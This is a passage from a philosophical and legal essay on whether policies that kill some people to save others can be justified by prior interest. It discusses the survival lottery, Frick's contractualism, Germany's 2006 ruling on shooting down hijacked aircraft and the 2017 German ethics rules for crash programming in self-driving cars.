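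The remaining consideration is that the rule was once in her interest. This matters somewhat, because the council can tell her that it did not count her life for less than anyone else's, but Kamm doubts that it can justify killing her. Kamm thinks bystanders are not permitted to turn trolleys towards people to keep rescue paths clear, even though it might well be in everyone's interest beforehand for them to do so. She also doesn't think that imposing a loss on someone must always have been in that person's interest beforehand. If five people will die unless someone takes five dollars from a rich man's wallet, she thinks a bystander may take the money, even if the man is so secure that he could never have gained from a rule of helping.

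Guido Pincione, the philosopher she is answering, also relied on more than prior interest. He wanted to show that the trolley case is a problem for libertarians, who oppose harming some people to help others. To do this, he combined Thomson's condition about prior interest with Kamm's principle about how the harm comes about. The ambulance probably meets Thomson's condition, at least in a town where everyone is equally exposed, but it doesn't satisfy Kamm's principle.

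Thomson later gave up the verdict her argument had supported. In 2008 she argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley, because the person on the side track has no duty to give up his life for the five and may well not agree to. Kamm replies that imposing a loss on someone is different from requiring him to volunteer for it. For example, a witness may give evidence that convicts a man, even though the man need not testify against himself. But she also thinks the person on the side track may send the trolley back if he can, even towards the five. A military draft is different, because a conscript may not ordinarily resist.

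Her contrast suggests a way to test the ambulance case. Suppose the trapped woman has a remote control that will stop the ambulance. If the advance agreement bound her as a draft binds a conscript, it would be wrong for her to use the remote, but hardly anyone would blame her for using it. Yet if every trapped pedestrian had one and used it, the town would again have five deaths a year. So people who think she may use it can't also hold that she must accept whatever rule gave her the best chance of survival in advance.

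### The survival lottery

A policy of killing healthy people for their organs can pass the same test of prior interest. John Harris, who objects to cars that "target" people, described such a policy in detail in 1975. In his survival lottery, everyone receives a number. Whenever doctors have two or more patients whom transplants could save, but no organs for them, a computer draws a number at random. The doctors kill the person who holds it and give the organs to the patients. Harris imagined that people would learn to say that the donor had "given life" to others. He defended the idea against several objections, and he had the dying patients argue that they are as innocent as the donor and ask why doctors should prefer his life to theirs.

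In a town of 10,000 where five people a year die for lack of organs, and one donor could save all five, the lottery cuts everyone's yearly risk from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The random draw also exposes everyone equally, since walkers are no more likely than anyone else to be chosen. If better prospects for everyone were enough to justify killing, the lottery would be easier to defend than the ambulance.

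Someone who judges rules ex ante can reply that these figures leave out the harms of living under a lottery. People would dread the draw and hide from the doctors, and some would take less care of themselves if a new heart were always available. These harms are real, but a large enough benefit could outweigh them. Suppose the lottery cut the yearly risk from 100 in 10,000 to 20, so that over fifty years it saved about a third of the town's people from an early death. Many residents might then put up with the dread, but it is much less clear that they would think the doctors entitled to kill whoever's number was drawn.

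A better reply is that the doctors need the donor's body, while the ambulance has no use for the pedestrian's. That difference probably makes the lottery worse. But Foot's doctor has no use for the bystander's body either, so the difference doesn't show that the ambulance may drive on. Relying on it also makes the verdict depend on how the one person dies, so prior interest alone is no longer enough.

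### Justifying each step

Johann Frick uses a vaccine case to support judging policies by each person's prospects, but he also limits that way of judging. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he considers a policy of choosing people by lot and forcing them into deadly medical experiments that would save many more lives. Before the draw, the policy improves everyone's chances of survival. After the draw, somebody has to take the chosen person to the laboratory, and nobody can truthfully tell that person that this improves his chances. Frick holds that a policy is acceptable only if those who carry it out can justify each step given what they know when they take it.

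His vaccine case passes the test because the doctors have nothing further to do after injecting the children, so they never act against a child they know will die. The survival lottery fails at the point where the surgeon operates, because he then acts against a person he knows will die.

The justification for not braking fails when a human is driving the ambulance. The council can justify its vote to everyone, but a driver who reaches the trapped woman has to justify to her his decision to drive on. She is now as certain to die if he continues as his patients are if he stops. He could tell her that there are five of them, but contractualism tries to avoid simply weighing a group's combined losses against one person's. Or he could say that killing her is no worse than failing to save them, which Foot would deny.

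His choice is easier to justify on the busy street, where he exposes a pedestrian to a 2 per cent chance of death to spare his patient a 10 per cent chance. The patient therefore has the larger complaint. Even if killing is three times as bad as letting die, the pedestrian's complaint has a weight of 6 against the patient's 10. Frick's requirement thus distinguishes two cases in which the residents face the same yearly risks.

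Ex ante contractualists who want to keep the device even in the lane can reply, among other things, that people owe each other justifications for general rules, and that someone whom a rule has protected for years can't reject it on the day it harms her, just as gamblers who lose a fair bet don't get their money back. But the woman in the lane never placed a bet, as the failure of hypothetical consent shows, and it would be strange if a year of lower risk obliged her to give up her life.

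Another reply is that Frick requires too much. In a military draft, as Kamm describes it, everyone must accept the risk of being called up, though nobody has to volunteer. Once called up, a conscript has worse prospects than his neighbour, and the officials know his name. No draft could be just if each step had to be in the interest of the person it falls on. But Frick requires only a justification, and a conscript usually faces a risk of death that officials can weigh against the threat to everyone else. An order that meant certain death for one named conscript would be much harder to defend and closer to the lane case.

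The most important reply for self-driving vehicles is that nobody takes the last step. With a driverless ambulance, the council votes, engineers write the software and a dispatcher sends the vehicle out. None of them knows who will be in the lane, and each can say that the device gives everyone better odds. By the time the sensors detect the woman, no person has anything left to do. Taken literally, then, Frick's requirement forbids a human driver to keep going but allows an ambulance to be programmed to do the same.

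That can't be right as it stands. Suppose a company automates the survival lottery, with robots that collect the donor and operate, and no switch to stop them. Every human action would then come before the draw, but replacing the surgeon with a robot hardly makes the lottery acceptable. Woollard reports in *The New Trolley Problem* that Brian Talbot and his colleagues think designing and deploying a machine to kill a particular person is hard to regard as less wrong than killing her directly, even though they don't regard the machine as an agent. Unlike the woman in the lane, the victim in their example, Agatha, is already identified when the machine is designed. They also argue that under certain kinds of uncertainty it can be permissible to build a machine that simply brings about the best results, even if people have duties not to act that way themselves.

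The engineers don't know who will be in the lane, but they know that the ambulance will drive over any trapped person it meets there. They can therefore ask how anyone could justify the instruction to whoever is trapped when the ambulance carries it out. The vaccine still passes this version of the test, because no doctor gives an instruction to act on a child whose fate is already known. The automated lottery and the ambulance both fail it. An ex ante contractualist will object that the question relies on the ex post view, because it considers the person who turns out to be there. To some extent it does. But if we reject the question for that reason, a town can make almost any killing acceptable by delegating it to a machine early enough.

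### A policy, a lock and a warning

A council's "precommitment" about its ambulances can mean adopting a policy, removing everyone's power to depart from it, or announcing it. These often go together, but a council can do any of them without the others.

If the council only adopts a policy of not braking, a human driver still decides whether to follow it. He can see the woman and brake, even if he loses his job for it. The policy makes the council partly responsible for her death but otherwise changes little, because a driver who follows it still knowingly kills her at the moment of the crash.

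The case changes more if the council replaces the driver with software that nobody can override. The last human decision then comes when somebody sends the ambulance out, or months earlier when the engineers program the software. If any person kills the woman, they do so by that earlier act, knowing only that the ambulances will probably run somebody over this year.

The council's ignorance of who will suffer is a poor excuse, because the council arranged it. Such ignorance ordinarily counts in someone's favour because he had no way of finding out. The ambulance's sensors will detect the woman in time to stop, but the council has programmed the software to ignore what they detect. A driver who shut his eyes at every crossing, so as never to run over anyone he could see, would be no less to blame.

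Councils seldom remove the power completely, either. If someone in a control room can see the lane on a screen and stop the ambulance, he is in the same position as a driver. If the council can change the software overnight, it renews its decision every day it leaves the device in place. After a year with one death, it knows much more about whom the device endangers than it did when it voted, and it has to justify keeping the device for another year in light of that knowledge.

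Announcing the policy doesn't change who the killer is or when the killing happens, but it does change what the potential victims know. Most people who read the signs or recognise the siren will keep out of the road. Suppose the warning cuts the number of encounters on the busy street from fifty a year to ten. An ambulance that drives on then kills a pedestrian once every five years on average. Kamm's point about liability suggests that a warning may also shift some of the blame, since someone who ignores it and crosses has helped to create the danger. A warning doesn't help a toddler or someone whose foot is caught in a grating.

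The council could also announce that its ambulances never brake and then have them brake anyway. With ten encounters a year, about one patient would die because of the braking, which is the same toll the device was supposed to achieve, and no ambulance would drive over anyone. But the bluff requires deceiving the public, and it would probably fail as soon as somebody filmed an ambulance stopping.

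### Binding oneself to do wrong

Gregory Kavka examined a similar difficulty about threats in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a government can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but retaliation would kill huge numbers of innocent people and do no good. Forming the intention seems right because it will probably prevent the attack, even though carrying it out would be wrong. Yet most people believe it is wrong to intend to do something wrong. Kavka thought this belief fails in such cases. He also thought that good, clear-headed leaders can't sincerely intend to do what they know they would have no reason to do, so they might have to make themselves worse people to protect everyone.

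An automatic device would solve the problem for both the leaders and a town whose drivers always brake, without corrupting anyone. Someone might conclude that the council may install it even if it would be wrong for any driver to drive on. They might argue that if a government may bind itself to an unjust retaliation, a town may surely bind itself to running over one person a year.

A deterrent threat does good without being carried out, so the intention can seem right even if the act would be wrong. The device, by contrast, saves patients only when the ambulance drives over somebody. If those acts are wrong, the policy has no separate benefit to outweigh them. If they are right because they save five lives for one, there is no paradox, and a human driver should do the same. So the council cannot use Kavka's argument to approve of the device while condemning the driver.

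It is more helpful on the busy street, where the warning keeps people out of the road and the ambulance seldom risks hitting anyone. An ambulance that brakes for people who can't get out of the way loses little of its deterrent effect, because those people can't respond to a threat anyway. If a council worries that any exception would weaken the threat, it can print this one on the signs.

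## The German judgment on shooting down hijacked aircraft

Section 14(3) of Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the air force to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. Parliament had thus approved a killing before anyone knew who the victims would be, much as a council does if it programs its ambulances not to brake. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court, which tests German statutes against the constitution (the Basic Law), declared the provision void (1 BvR 357/05). German lawyers treat the shoot-down as the standard example of a forbidden sacrifice, and the ethics commission of 2017 had to explain why it thought cars were different.

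### The power to shoot

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) traces the Act to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a hijacking in January 2003. In the hijacking, an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour they realised that he was a confused man acting alone. He got his call, landed and did not resist arrest.

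The Act made shooting down a plane the last of several steps. The air force first had to observe the plane and try to warn and redirect it. It could then force the plane off course, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. Pilots could attack only if nothing else would work and the circumstances indicated that the hijackers meant to kill people with the plane. Only the defence minister or a cabinet colleague standing in could give the order.

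Six people challenged the Act, though no hijacking was under way. The Court heard them because they flew often and couldn't be expected to delay their challenge until the air force shot at them. Their position was much like that of the residents of the ambulance town, since a frequent flyer may also work in a tower and can't know whether the rule will kill her or save her. But the Court asked what the rule would let the state do to the people on board at the moment of the order, rather than comparing anyone's chances with and without the rule.

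### Passengers as objects

Article 2(2) of the Basic Law protects the right to life but lets parliament limit it by statute. Such statutes allow German police to shoot a gunman to save his hostage. Article 1(1) makes human dignity inviolable. The Court read the two articles together to mean that no statute may limit the right to life in a way that violates dignity.

Courts normally weigh a limit on a right against the good it does, and many lawyers had expected the court to do so here. Reimer (2006), in *Die Schwäche des Rechtsstaats ist seine Stärke* ("the weakness of the constitutional state is its strength"), explains that a violation of dignity rules out this weighing, so the number of people in the tower is irrelevant.

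Under the Court's established formula, dignity forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The passengers can neither influence what happens nor escape. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and the Court held that the state does the same if it shoots down the aircraft, because it alone decides whether they live and it kills them as a means of saving others.

Calling the passengers a "means" is imprecise, because shooting down an empty plane would protect the tower just as well. In the footbridge case, by contrast, the man's body is what stops the trolley. The passengers' deaths are an almost certain side effect, although German criminal law generally treats a result as intended if the person acting knows it will follow. The Court's stronger point is that the passengers did nothing to cause the danger and can do nothing to end it.

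That also explains why the Court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only hijackers aboard. The hijackers can turn away at any time, and holding them to the consequences of their own choice treats them as responsible people.

Even then, wreckage might kill someone on the ground. The Court left the assessment of this danger to whoever decides in the particular case. Based on the evidence it heard, the Court said nobody should shoot down a plane where falling debris is certain to hurt people in a densely populated area. It did not settle what should happen when the danger is smaller. Reimer draws the line more sharply, arguing that in an extreme case, saving a victim may justify unavoidably endangering uninvolved people, but the state may not deliberately kill them to reduce a mere risk to others.

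### Minutes to live

Suppose a hijacked plane carries 150 innocent people towards a tower with 1,000 people inside. If nobody shoots and everyone dies, the toll is 1,150. If the air force shoots the plane down, only the 150 on board die, a few minutes sooner than they would have anyway. The case for killing is stronger here than in the trolley and ambulance cases, where the one person would otherwise have lived.

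The Court rejected the argument that the passengers are "doomed anyway", because the Basic Law protects every life equally, however little of it remains. Denying this withholds respect from people when they are most helpless. Similarly, a doctor who kills a patient with an hour to live has still killed him. A defender of the Act could reply that the passengers' lives count fully but that shooting down the plane takes very little from them. The Court's appeal to equality doesn't fully answer that reply, although it does prevent the state from treating the passengers as already dead.

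The Court also answered that the state will seldom know that the people on board are doomed. It noted that the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly after passengers intervened. A German pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the judges that fighter pilots can get only so close to a suspicious plane and that the hijackers' aims generally remain speculation to the end. A cabin crew organisation said that messages between cabin, cockpit and ground easily go wrong while the situation changes within seconds. In the fuller of two official translations, the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) adds that the long chain of decisions takes time but a plane can cross Germany quickly, so officials may act too soon.

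On the figures above, a minister who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would shoot once he put the chance of an attack above about 13 per cent (150 divided by 1,150). About seven in eight of the planes shot down at that threshold would otherwise have landed safely, as the Frankfurt plane did after its hijacker had announced an attack.

The argument from uncertainty would not by itself rule out every law allowing a hijacked aircraft to be shot down, because a stricter statute could have required much more certainty. The argument from equal protection applies even when the facts are clear.

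### Consent and sacrifice

The Court rejected the suggestion that people who board a plane consent to the air force shooting it down if hijackers seize it, calling this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts supports the same conclusion. The Court also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon, because that would treat them as things.

The court saw no need to decide whether citizens might have to give their lives to save the state itself, because the Act covered serious incidents in general, including those caused by ordinary criminals and mentally unstable individuals. Reimer discusses the legal philosopher Michael Pawlik, who thinks a state may in principle demand such a sacrifice when its existence is at stake, provided that it compensates the bereaved and meets other conditions. Section 14(3) would have been invalid even under Pawlik's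 conditions.

The Court also held that the federal parliament had no power to let the armed forces use military weapons in what the constitution treats as disaster relief. Reimer points out that this ground alone was enough to void the provision, so the reasoning about dignity was, strictly speaking, unnecessary. But dignity is now the main objection to such a provision, because parliament can amend the rules on the armed forces with a two-thirds majority, whereas Article 79(3) of the Basic Law protects the principle of human dignity from amendment. In 2012 the Court also relaxed the ban on military weapons for catastrophes of exceptional scale.

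### Welzel's switchman

The Court left open how criminal judges should treat a minister or pilot who shot down a plane anyway. It cited post-war decisions on comparable cases, in which doctors who had taken part in the Nazi killing of psychiatric patients said they had given up some patients to save others.

The criminal lawyer Hans Welzel examined this kind of conflict in 1951, sixteen years before Foot published her trolley case. In his example, a freight wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and races towards a station where a passenger train is standing. A railway official sees that many people will die and, at the last moment, diverts the wagon onto the only siding, where it kills three workmen, as he knew it would.

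German criminal law treats whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it was culpable as separate questions. Killing an attacker in self-defence is lawful. If two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and one pushes the other off, he acts unlawfully, but the law may excuse him because it would be unreasonable to require him to let himself drown.

The present Criminal Code has a section for each kind of necessity. Section 34 makes an act lawful if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, and most German lawyers hold that a larger number of lives doesn't outweigh a smaller one. Section 35 excuses people who act unlawfully to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. The official isn't related or close to the passengers, so neither section covers him. Welzel argued that the official was still not culpable, and lawyers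 now call this a supra-statutory excuse.

Whether switching the points is lawful matters to the workmen, even if the official goes unpunished either way. German law allows force in self-defence only against an unlawful attack. Switching the points is unlawful, so a workman who sees the official reach for the lever may fight him off. Kamm similarly holds that the person on the side track may send the trolley back.

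An excuse also depends on the person and the pressure he was under. Welzel's official had seconds to decide, while a parliament has months to draft a statute, which then gives permission to everyone who acts under it. The Court could therefore forbid the legislature to make the killing lawful without deciding whether a pilot should go to prison for it.

*Defending the Indefensible* (2006) welcomes this gap. It argues that the state's duty to protect life gives officials a power to shoot in the most extreme circumstances, but that parliament should not put this power in a statute. It also argues that an official who gives the order should have to face her own conscience and the consequences. This goes further than the Court, which left open only the question of criminal liability. It is also hard on the pilot because, as Reimer observes, a constitutional state promises to give its officials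 only lawful orders. Nor can a minister plan air defence around the hope of being excused afterwards.

### The people in the tower

Josef Isensee, one of Germany's most prominent constitutional lawyers, wrote probably the harshest criticism of the judgment. He thought it surrendered absolute dignity while appearing to uphold it, because the Court considered only the people on the plane and made their protection absolute by removing protection from the people below. As a result, he argued, the hijackers gain safe passage, while a state that exists chiefly to keep its citizens safe must do nothing and may disclaim responsibility. Isensee also thought the hijackers really had made the passengers part of a weapon, which was no less dangerous because they had done so by force.

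Clemens Binninger, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, warned that Germany might have to watch a plane fly into a building, according to the Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*.

Reimer's article contains an answer to Isensee, though it does not name him. The right to life requires the state both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from others. When the state can save some people only by killing others, Reimer gives priority to the duty not to kill, because the constitution states it more categorically and because it tells officials exactly what they must not do, whereas the duty to protect lets them choose among many measures. The Court likewise held that the state may protect people only by means the constitution allows.

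Defenders of the Act had relied on the case of Hanns Martin Schleyer, an employers' leader whom left-wing terrorists kidnapped in 1977. The Court refused to make the government release prisoners to save him, and his captors killed him. Some lawyers concluded that the government may decide freely whenever it must choose between one life and another. Reimer replies that only the terrorists could have killed in the Schleyer case. The government at most failed to prevent a killing, while a fighter pilot who shoots down an airliner kills everyone aboard.

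Reimer also sees other differences between the two groups. The passengers are identifiable people who will almost certainly die if the air force shoots. Nobody can yet say exactly who on the ground is in danger, and the hijackers may miss. He adds that the passengers need the state's protection too, but questions how much this can count if the state cannot save them.

This answers Isensee's charge that the Court ignored the people below, because it gives a reason for ranking the claims as the Court did. But someone who thinks standing by can be as bad as killing will find the result no easier to accept. Reimer concedes that philosophers may choose the utilitarian course, but denies that they can prove it to everyone else. He also accepts that the judgment might attract terrorists to Germany, and suggests that the state may therefore have to do more to prevent hijackings, for instance with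 stricter baggage checks and stronger cockpit doors.

### The features behind the prohibition

The Court never said whether a killing must have all of the following features to be forbidden, or whether fewer would do.

- Known victims: when the minister gives the order, the people who will die are already aboard. Officials could read many of their names from a passenger list.
- Near-certain death: the Court assumed that shooting would bring the plane down in virtually every case and in all probability kill everyone in it.
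- A decision in the situation: the Act authorised the shooting, but a minister would order it with the plane in the air, on whatever he could learn in a few minutes.
- The state as killer: soldiers would fire on a minister's order under an Act of parliament, and the constitution binds all of them to respect the dignity of the people on board.

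## The German ethics commission's rules of 2017

Ten years after the aircraft judgment, Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The fourteen members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the ADAC motoring club, the head of the consumer federation, a former federal prosecutor, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and professors of law, philosophy and business ethics. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer, led the working group on unavoidable harm. The members test-drove automated cars and heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemmas.

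Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the results in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules had no legal force, but that August the government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Many of the rules concern data, liability or the handover between car and driver. Under rule 5, manufacturers should build cars that drive defensively enough to avoid dilemmas. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover crashes that still happen.

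### Life before property

Under rule 7, protecting human life comes first when a dangerous situation is unavoidable. As far as the technology allows, manufacturers must program cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. If nobody is at risk of injury, the commission would generally prioritize protecting highly developed animals over property.

The commission knew that this rule would sometimes produce the wrong result. A car that hits a road tanker instead of a person may cause an oil spill, and damage to some installations could cut off a large city's electricity. To minimise injuries in every case, the car would have to predict such consequences, which no car could do. The commission still chose the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

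A strict priority is also hard to combine with probabilities. Suppose swerving would certainly wreck an empty parked van, while braking in lane has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bruising a cyclist. Taken literally, rule 7 requires the car to wreck the van. Engineers would presumably ignore risks below some threshold, but the commission didn't suggest one.

### No standard answer to a dilemma

Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The commission held that these choices depend on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It reasoned, as German lawyers do about Welzel's switchman, that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. Courts decide culpability afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and an engineer cannot turn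 their verdict into an instruction for future crashes. Instead, the commission wanted an independent federal agency to collect the lessons of real accidents.

In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could steer over the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children. If a programmer decides in advance what the car will do, someone other than the driver has made the choice, even if it is the correct one. The commission feared that people would lose their autonomy in matters of life and death, and that the state might prescribe the right way to die.

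This is a good reason not to program a car to sacrifice its driver. It doesn't apply to an empty car, and it carries less weight when the choice is between two strangers, because a driver who picks one of them isn't exercising autonomy over his own life.

Engineers also cannot obey rule 8 by leaving dilemmas out of the program, because the car will respond in some way in a crash anyway. The rule is easier to accept as a warning that every crash response will be open to criticism, though some responses can still be better than others.

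### Personal features and numbers

The first sentence of rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics who sat on the commission, gave an example of a forbidden program in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich: "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame". When the interviewer suggested that most drivers would spare a child before an older person, Lütge replied that a driver has a moral framework and can choose, whereas a manufacturer is programming a system for future scenarios.

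The second sentence prohibits offsetting victims against one another, that is, treating the lives saved as compensation for a life taken. According to the third, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The last forbids people who help create the risk from sacrificing anyone uninvolved.

In many crashes, the second and third sentences are compatible. A car that starts braking half a second earlier, for example, reduces injuries without weighing one person's life against another's. The sentences conflict only when a program lowers the danger to some people by raising it for others, as when the car turns away from five people and towards one. The commission tried to deal with that conflict in section 1.6 of its report.

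### The argument of section 1.6

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, as the Constitutional Court held in 2006, and lawmakers should respect this.
2. When engineers program a car to limit injuries, nobody yet knows who will be hurt.
3. Suppose the program lowers the risk to every road user in equal measure.
4. The program was then also in the interest of those it later sacrifices, until someone could identify them as the victims.
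5. Such a program could therefore be justified, at least without breaching the constitutional guarantee of human dignity.

The commission doesn't explain how step 5 follows from step 4. Presumably, a rule that served the victim's interests as much as anyone else's doesn't treat her as a mere object. The commission has in mind a program that would damage property rather than injure people, injure rather than kill, and harm fewer people rather than more. Lütge likewise says in the TUM interview that a car shouldn't kill one person when it could graze several instead.

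The commission says that such programming "could" be justified, not that manufacturers must adopt it. It also addresses only dignity, leaving open whether such programming is compatible with criminal law.

Step 2 is questionable. According to the BMVI report, the car must forecast probabilities from within the situation, while the identity of the injured is still unknown. But the car makes its forecast at the moment of the crash, when its sensors may already have located everyone nearby. The engineers are the ones who don't know the victims, because they did their work months earlier. The argument therefore depends on judging the program ex ante, and the ambulance case gave reasons to doubt that prior interest is enough to make a killing acceptable.

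### Vaccination and airbags

The commission compares this kind of programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine lowers the general risk of disease but harms a few of the people who receive it. Nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed, so everyone has an interest in the vaccination.

This fits the position at design time fairly well, because lawmakers who approve a crash program don't know whom it will harm either.

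The comparison with vaccination becomes weaker once the car encounters actual people. A nurse vaccinates a child partly to protect that child, so even an injection that goes wrong was meant to help the child, whereas a car that swerves towards one person to avoid five does nothing for that person. Doctors also withhold a vaccine from a child they know to be dangerously allergic to it. A car programmed on the same principle would stop trying to minimise the number of victims as soon as it detected whom this would harm, so it would never swerve towards the one person.

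The commission gives the example of an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it to minimise such risks. The commission applies the same principle to systems that avoid collisions.

That comparison works for a car whose software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, but not for a car that steers towards one person because its makers programmed it to hit as few people as possible, since that car is working as intended. A closer parallel would be an airbag that inflates as designed, with enough force to save a heavy man, and breaks a small woman's neck. Small passengers could fairly ask the manufacturer for a gentler airbag, even if it saved slightly fewer people overall. A pedestrian has a further complaint, because the car, unlike the airbag, was not there to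 protect the person it hit.

### How a crash program differs from the hijacked aircraft

An interviewer asked Lütge whether a program that reduces casualties contradicts the 2006 judgment. Lütge saw an important difference, because a hijacked plane contains real people whom officials can identify, and nobody may decide to bring about an individual's death. A crash program, he said, reduces casualties in general "without knowing who the victims are or classifying them beforehand".

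This is true of the engineers and was equally true of the German parliament when it passed the Aviation Security Act, yet the Court still declared the power to shoot void. The lawmakers' ignorance therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

A more plausible difference is that under the Act a minister would have ordered the attack with the passengers already in the air, whereas no person decides anything in the last second before a car crash. But if parliament had instead installed missiles that fired automatically at any airliner meeting certain criteria, nobody would have decided to kill particular passengers, and it is hard to believe that the Court would have found this any more acceptable.

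The commission could reply that the missiles fail its other condition because they wouldn't reduce everyone's risk in equal measure. People who fly every week would bear more of the risk than people who never fly. That reply is reasonable, but it means the case for crash programs rests mainly on how they distribute risk and much less on the victims' anonymity.

The difference in the probability of death is more convincing. The Court assumed that shooting down the plane would almost certainly kill everyone aboard. A car that swerves and brakes may miss the person on the verge, or hit her slowly enough for her to survive. In many crashes, the program trades one probability of injury against another. The difference shrinks at high speed and disappears if the car can predict that the person has no chance of surviving.

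The state's role also differs, because soldiers would have fired at the plane on a minister's orders, while a private company programs a car. The state is only indirectly involved if it permits casualty-minimising programming, but a statute requiring it would be much closer to the Act of 2005.

### Testing the equal-measure condition

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the words "in equal measure". Suppose human-driven traffic exposes each of 1,000 people to a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million. Of these, 900 usually walk in groups and 100 usually walk alone. A manufacturer then introduces a program that steers cars away from groups. It cuts the group walkers' risk to 4 in a million but raises the lone walkers' risk to 16 in a million, because cars now sometimes turn towards them.

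The average falls to 5.2, so the program almost halves the number of deaths. It still fails the commission's condition, because it makes the lone walkers worse off. The program was never in the interest of a lone walker killed by such a car, and step 4 of the argument doesn't apply to her.

Suppose the manufacturer improves the program so that the lone walkers' risk falls to 9. Everyone gains, though the group walkers gain far more. The table compares these programs with cars that simply brake in their lane, which in this example cuts everyone's risk to 5. The last column gives the yearly deaths in a region of 10 million people with the same mix of walkers.

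| Traffic | Group walkers' risk per million | Lone walkers' risk per million | Average risk | Deaths in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Cars that spare groups | 4 | 16 | 5.2 | 52 |
| Improved version | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Cars that only brake | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Read literally, the condition also rules out the improved version, because a cut of 6 per million isn't equal to a cut of 1. But the argument from interest doesn't need equal gains. A lone walker whose risk falls from 10 to 9 is better off than she was, even if her neighbours' risk falls further. If the commission wanted equal gains, it needed a separate reason, such as a belief that the state should protect everybody's life to the same extent. Acting on that belief can lead to more deaths. If braking alone had reduced everyone's risk only to 8, the region would have 80 deaths a year instead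 of the improved version's 45, with only one fewer among the lone walkers.

The commission also didn't specify the baseline for comparison. Rule 2 allows the licensing of automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and by that standard the improved version benefits everyone. But the manufacturer could have sold cars that only brake. Compared with those, the improved version saves five lives a year in the region and raises the number of lone walkers killed from five to nine. A lone walker has no reason to accept human driving as the baseline when engineers could have chosen a program that was safer for her. If the argument is meant to justify the program to each person, the fairer comparison is probably with the other programs the engineers could have chosen.

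"Equal measure" is even harder to interpret when people start with different risks. Suppose a cyclist's risk of death is 50 per million and a motorist's is 5. Halving both risks brings them to 25 and 2.5, while subtracting 4 from each brings them to 46 and 1. The commission's report doesn't specify which of these counts as an equal reduction.

A defender could reply that these risks should even out to some extent over a lifetime, since people who usually walk alone sometimes go out with friends, and most people who walk in groups are sometimes alone. This is right for many people, but not for a widow who walks alone every morning. If old people walk alone more often than others, a program that only counts people will in practice put them at greater risk, even though nobody programmed the car to distinguish by age.

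Sensors can produce similar effects. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review article on the ethics of these cars, points out that children are harder to detect because they are small, and that cars can't always tell how many people are present. For example, a car will count a group of three as two if it misses the smallest child. Hölzer also warns that a fall in total accidents may hide a shift of danger from people inside cars to vulnerable road users outside. In that case, risk would rise for many more people than a hundred lone walkers.

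### The careful pedestrian

In a footnote, the commission refers to an article by Alexander Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for further discussion. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* ("self-driving cars and trolley problems") (Hevelke 2016) examines a program that weighs potential victims against one another to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Besides the question of who should decide, it considers whether the program might use its victims as instruments, raise the risk for certain groups, create bad incentives or be unfair.

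The commission's argument addresses the first two. The program arguably doesn't use the victims as instruments, because nobody knows in advance who they will be and the program served their interests too. The equal-measure condition protects groups whose risk might otherwise rise. Section 1.6 covers incentives and fairness in much less depth.

A later example in *Ethical Non-comparability* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022) shows why fairness matters. Six people walk into the street without looking, and a self-driving car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its occupant or a pedestrian on the pavement. A program that simply minimised injuries would injure the occupant or the pedestrian if that was the only way to prevent worse injuries to the six. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think it unfair to make someone who did nothing wrong suffer for other people's carelessness. They concede that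 accidents often hurt innocent people, but here the manufacturer would have programmed the car to sacrifice them.

This is the problem of the lone walkers again. If the 900 people in the table are careless and the 100 are careful, a program that spares careless groups may lower the risk of the 900 to 4 and raise that of the 100 to 16. The program seldom rescues a careful pedestrian, so she can't regard it as insurance for herself. The last sentence of rule 9 may protect her if she counts as uninvolved. The equal-measure condition would also protect her, but only if someone compares the risks of careful and careless people, which accident statistics may not allow.

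If cars facing an unavoidable collision steer towards the best-protected vehicle, as in Lin's Volvo example, buyers have a reason to choose a less safe car. An equal cut in everyone's risk today could therefore disappear as people change what they buy.

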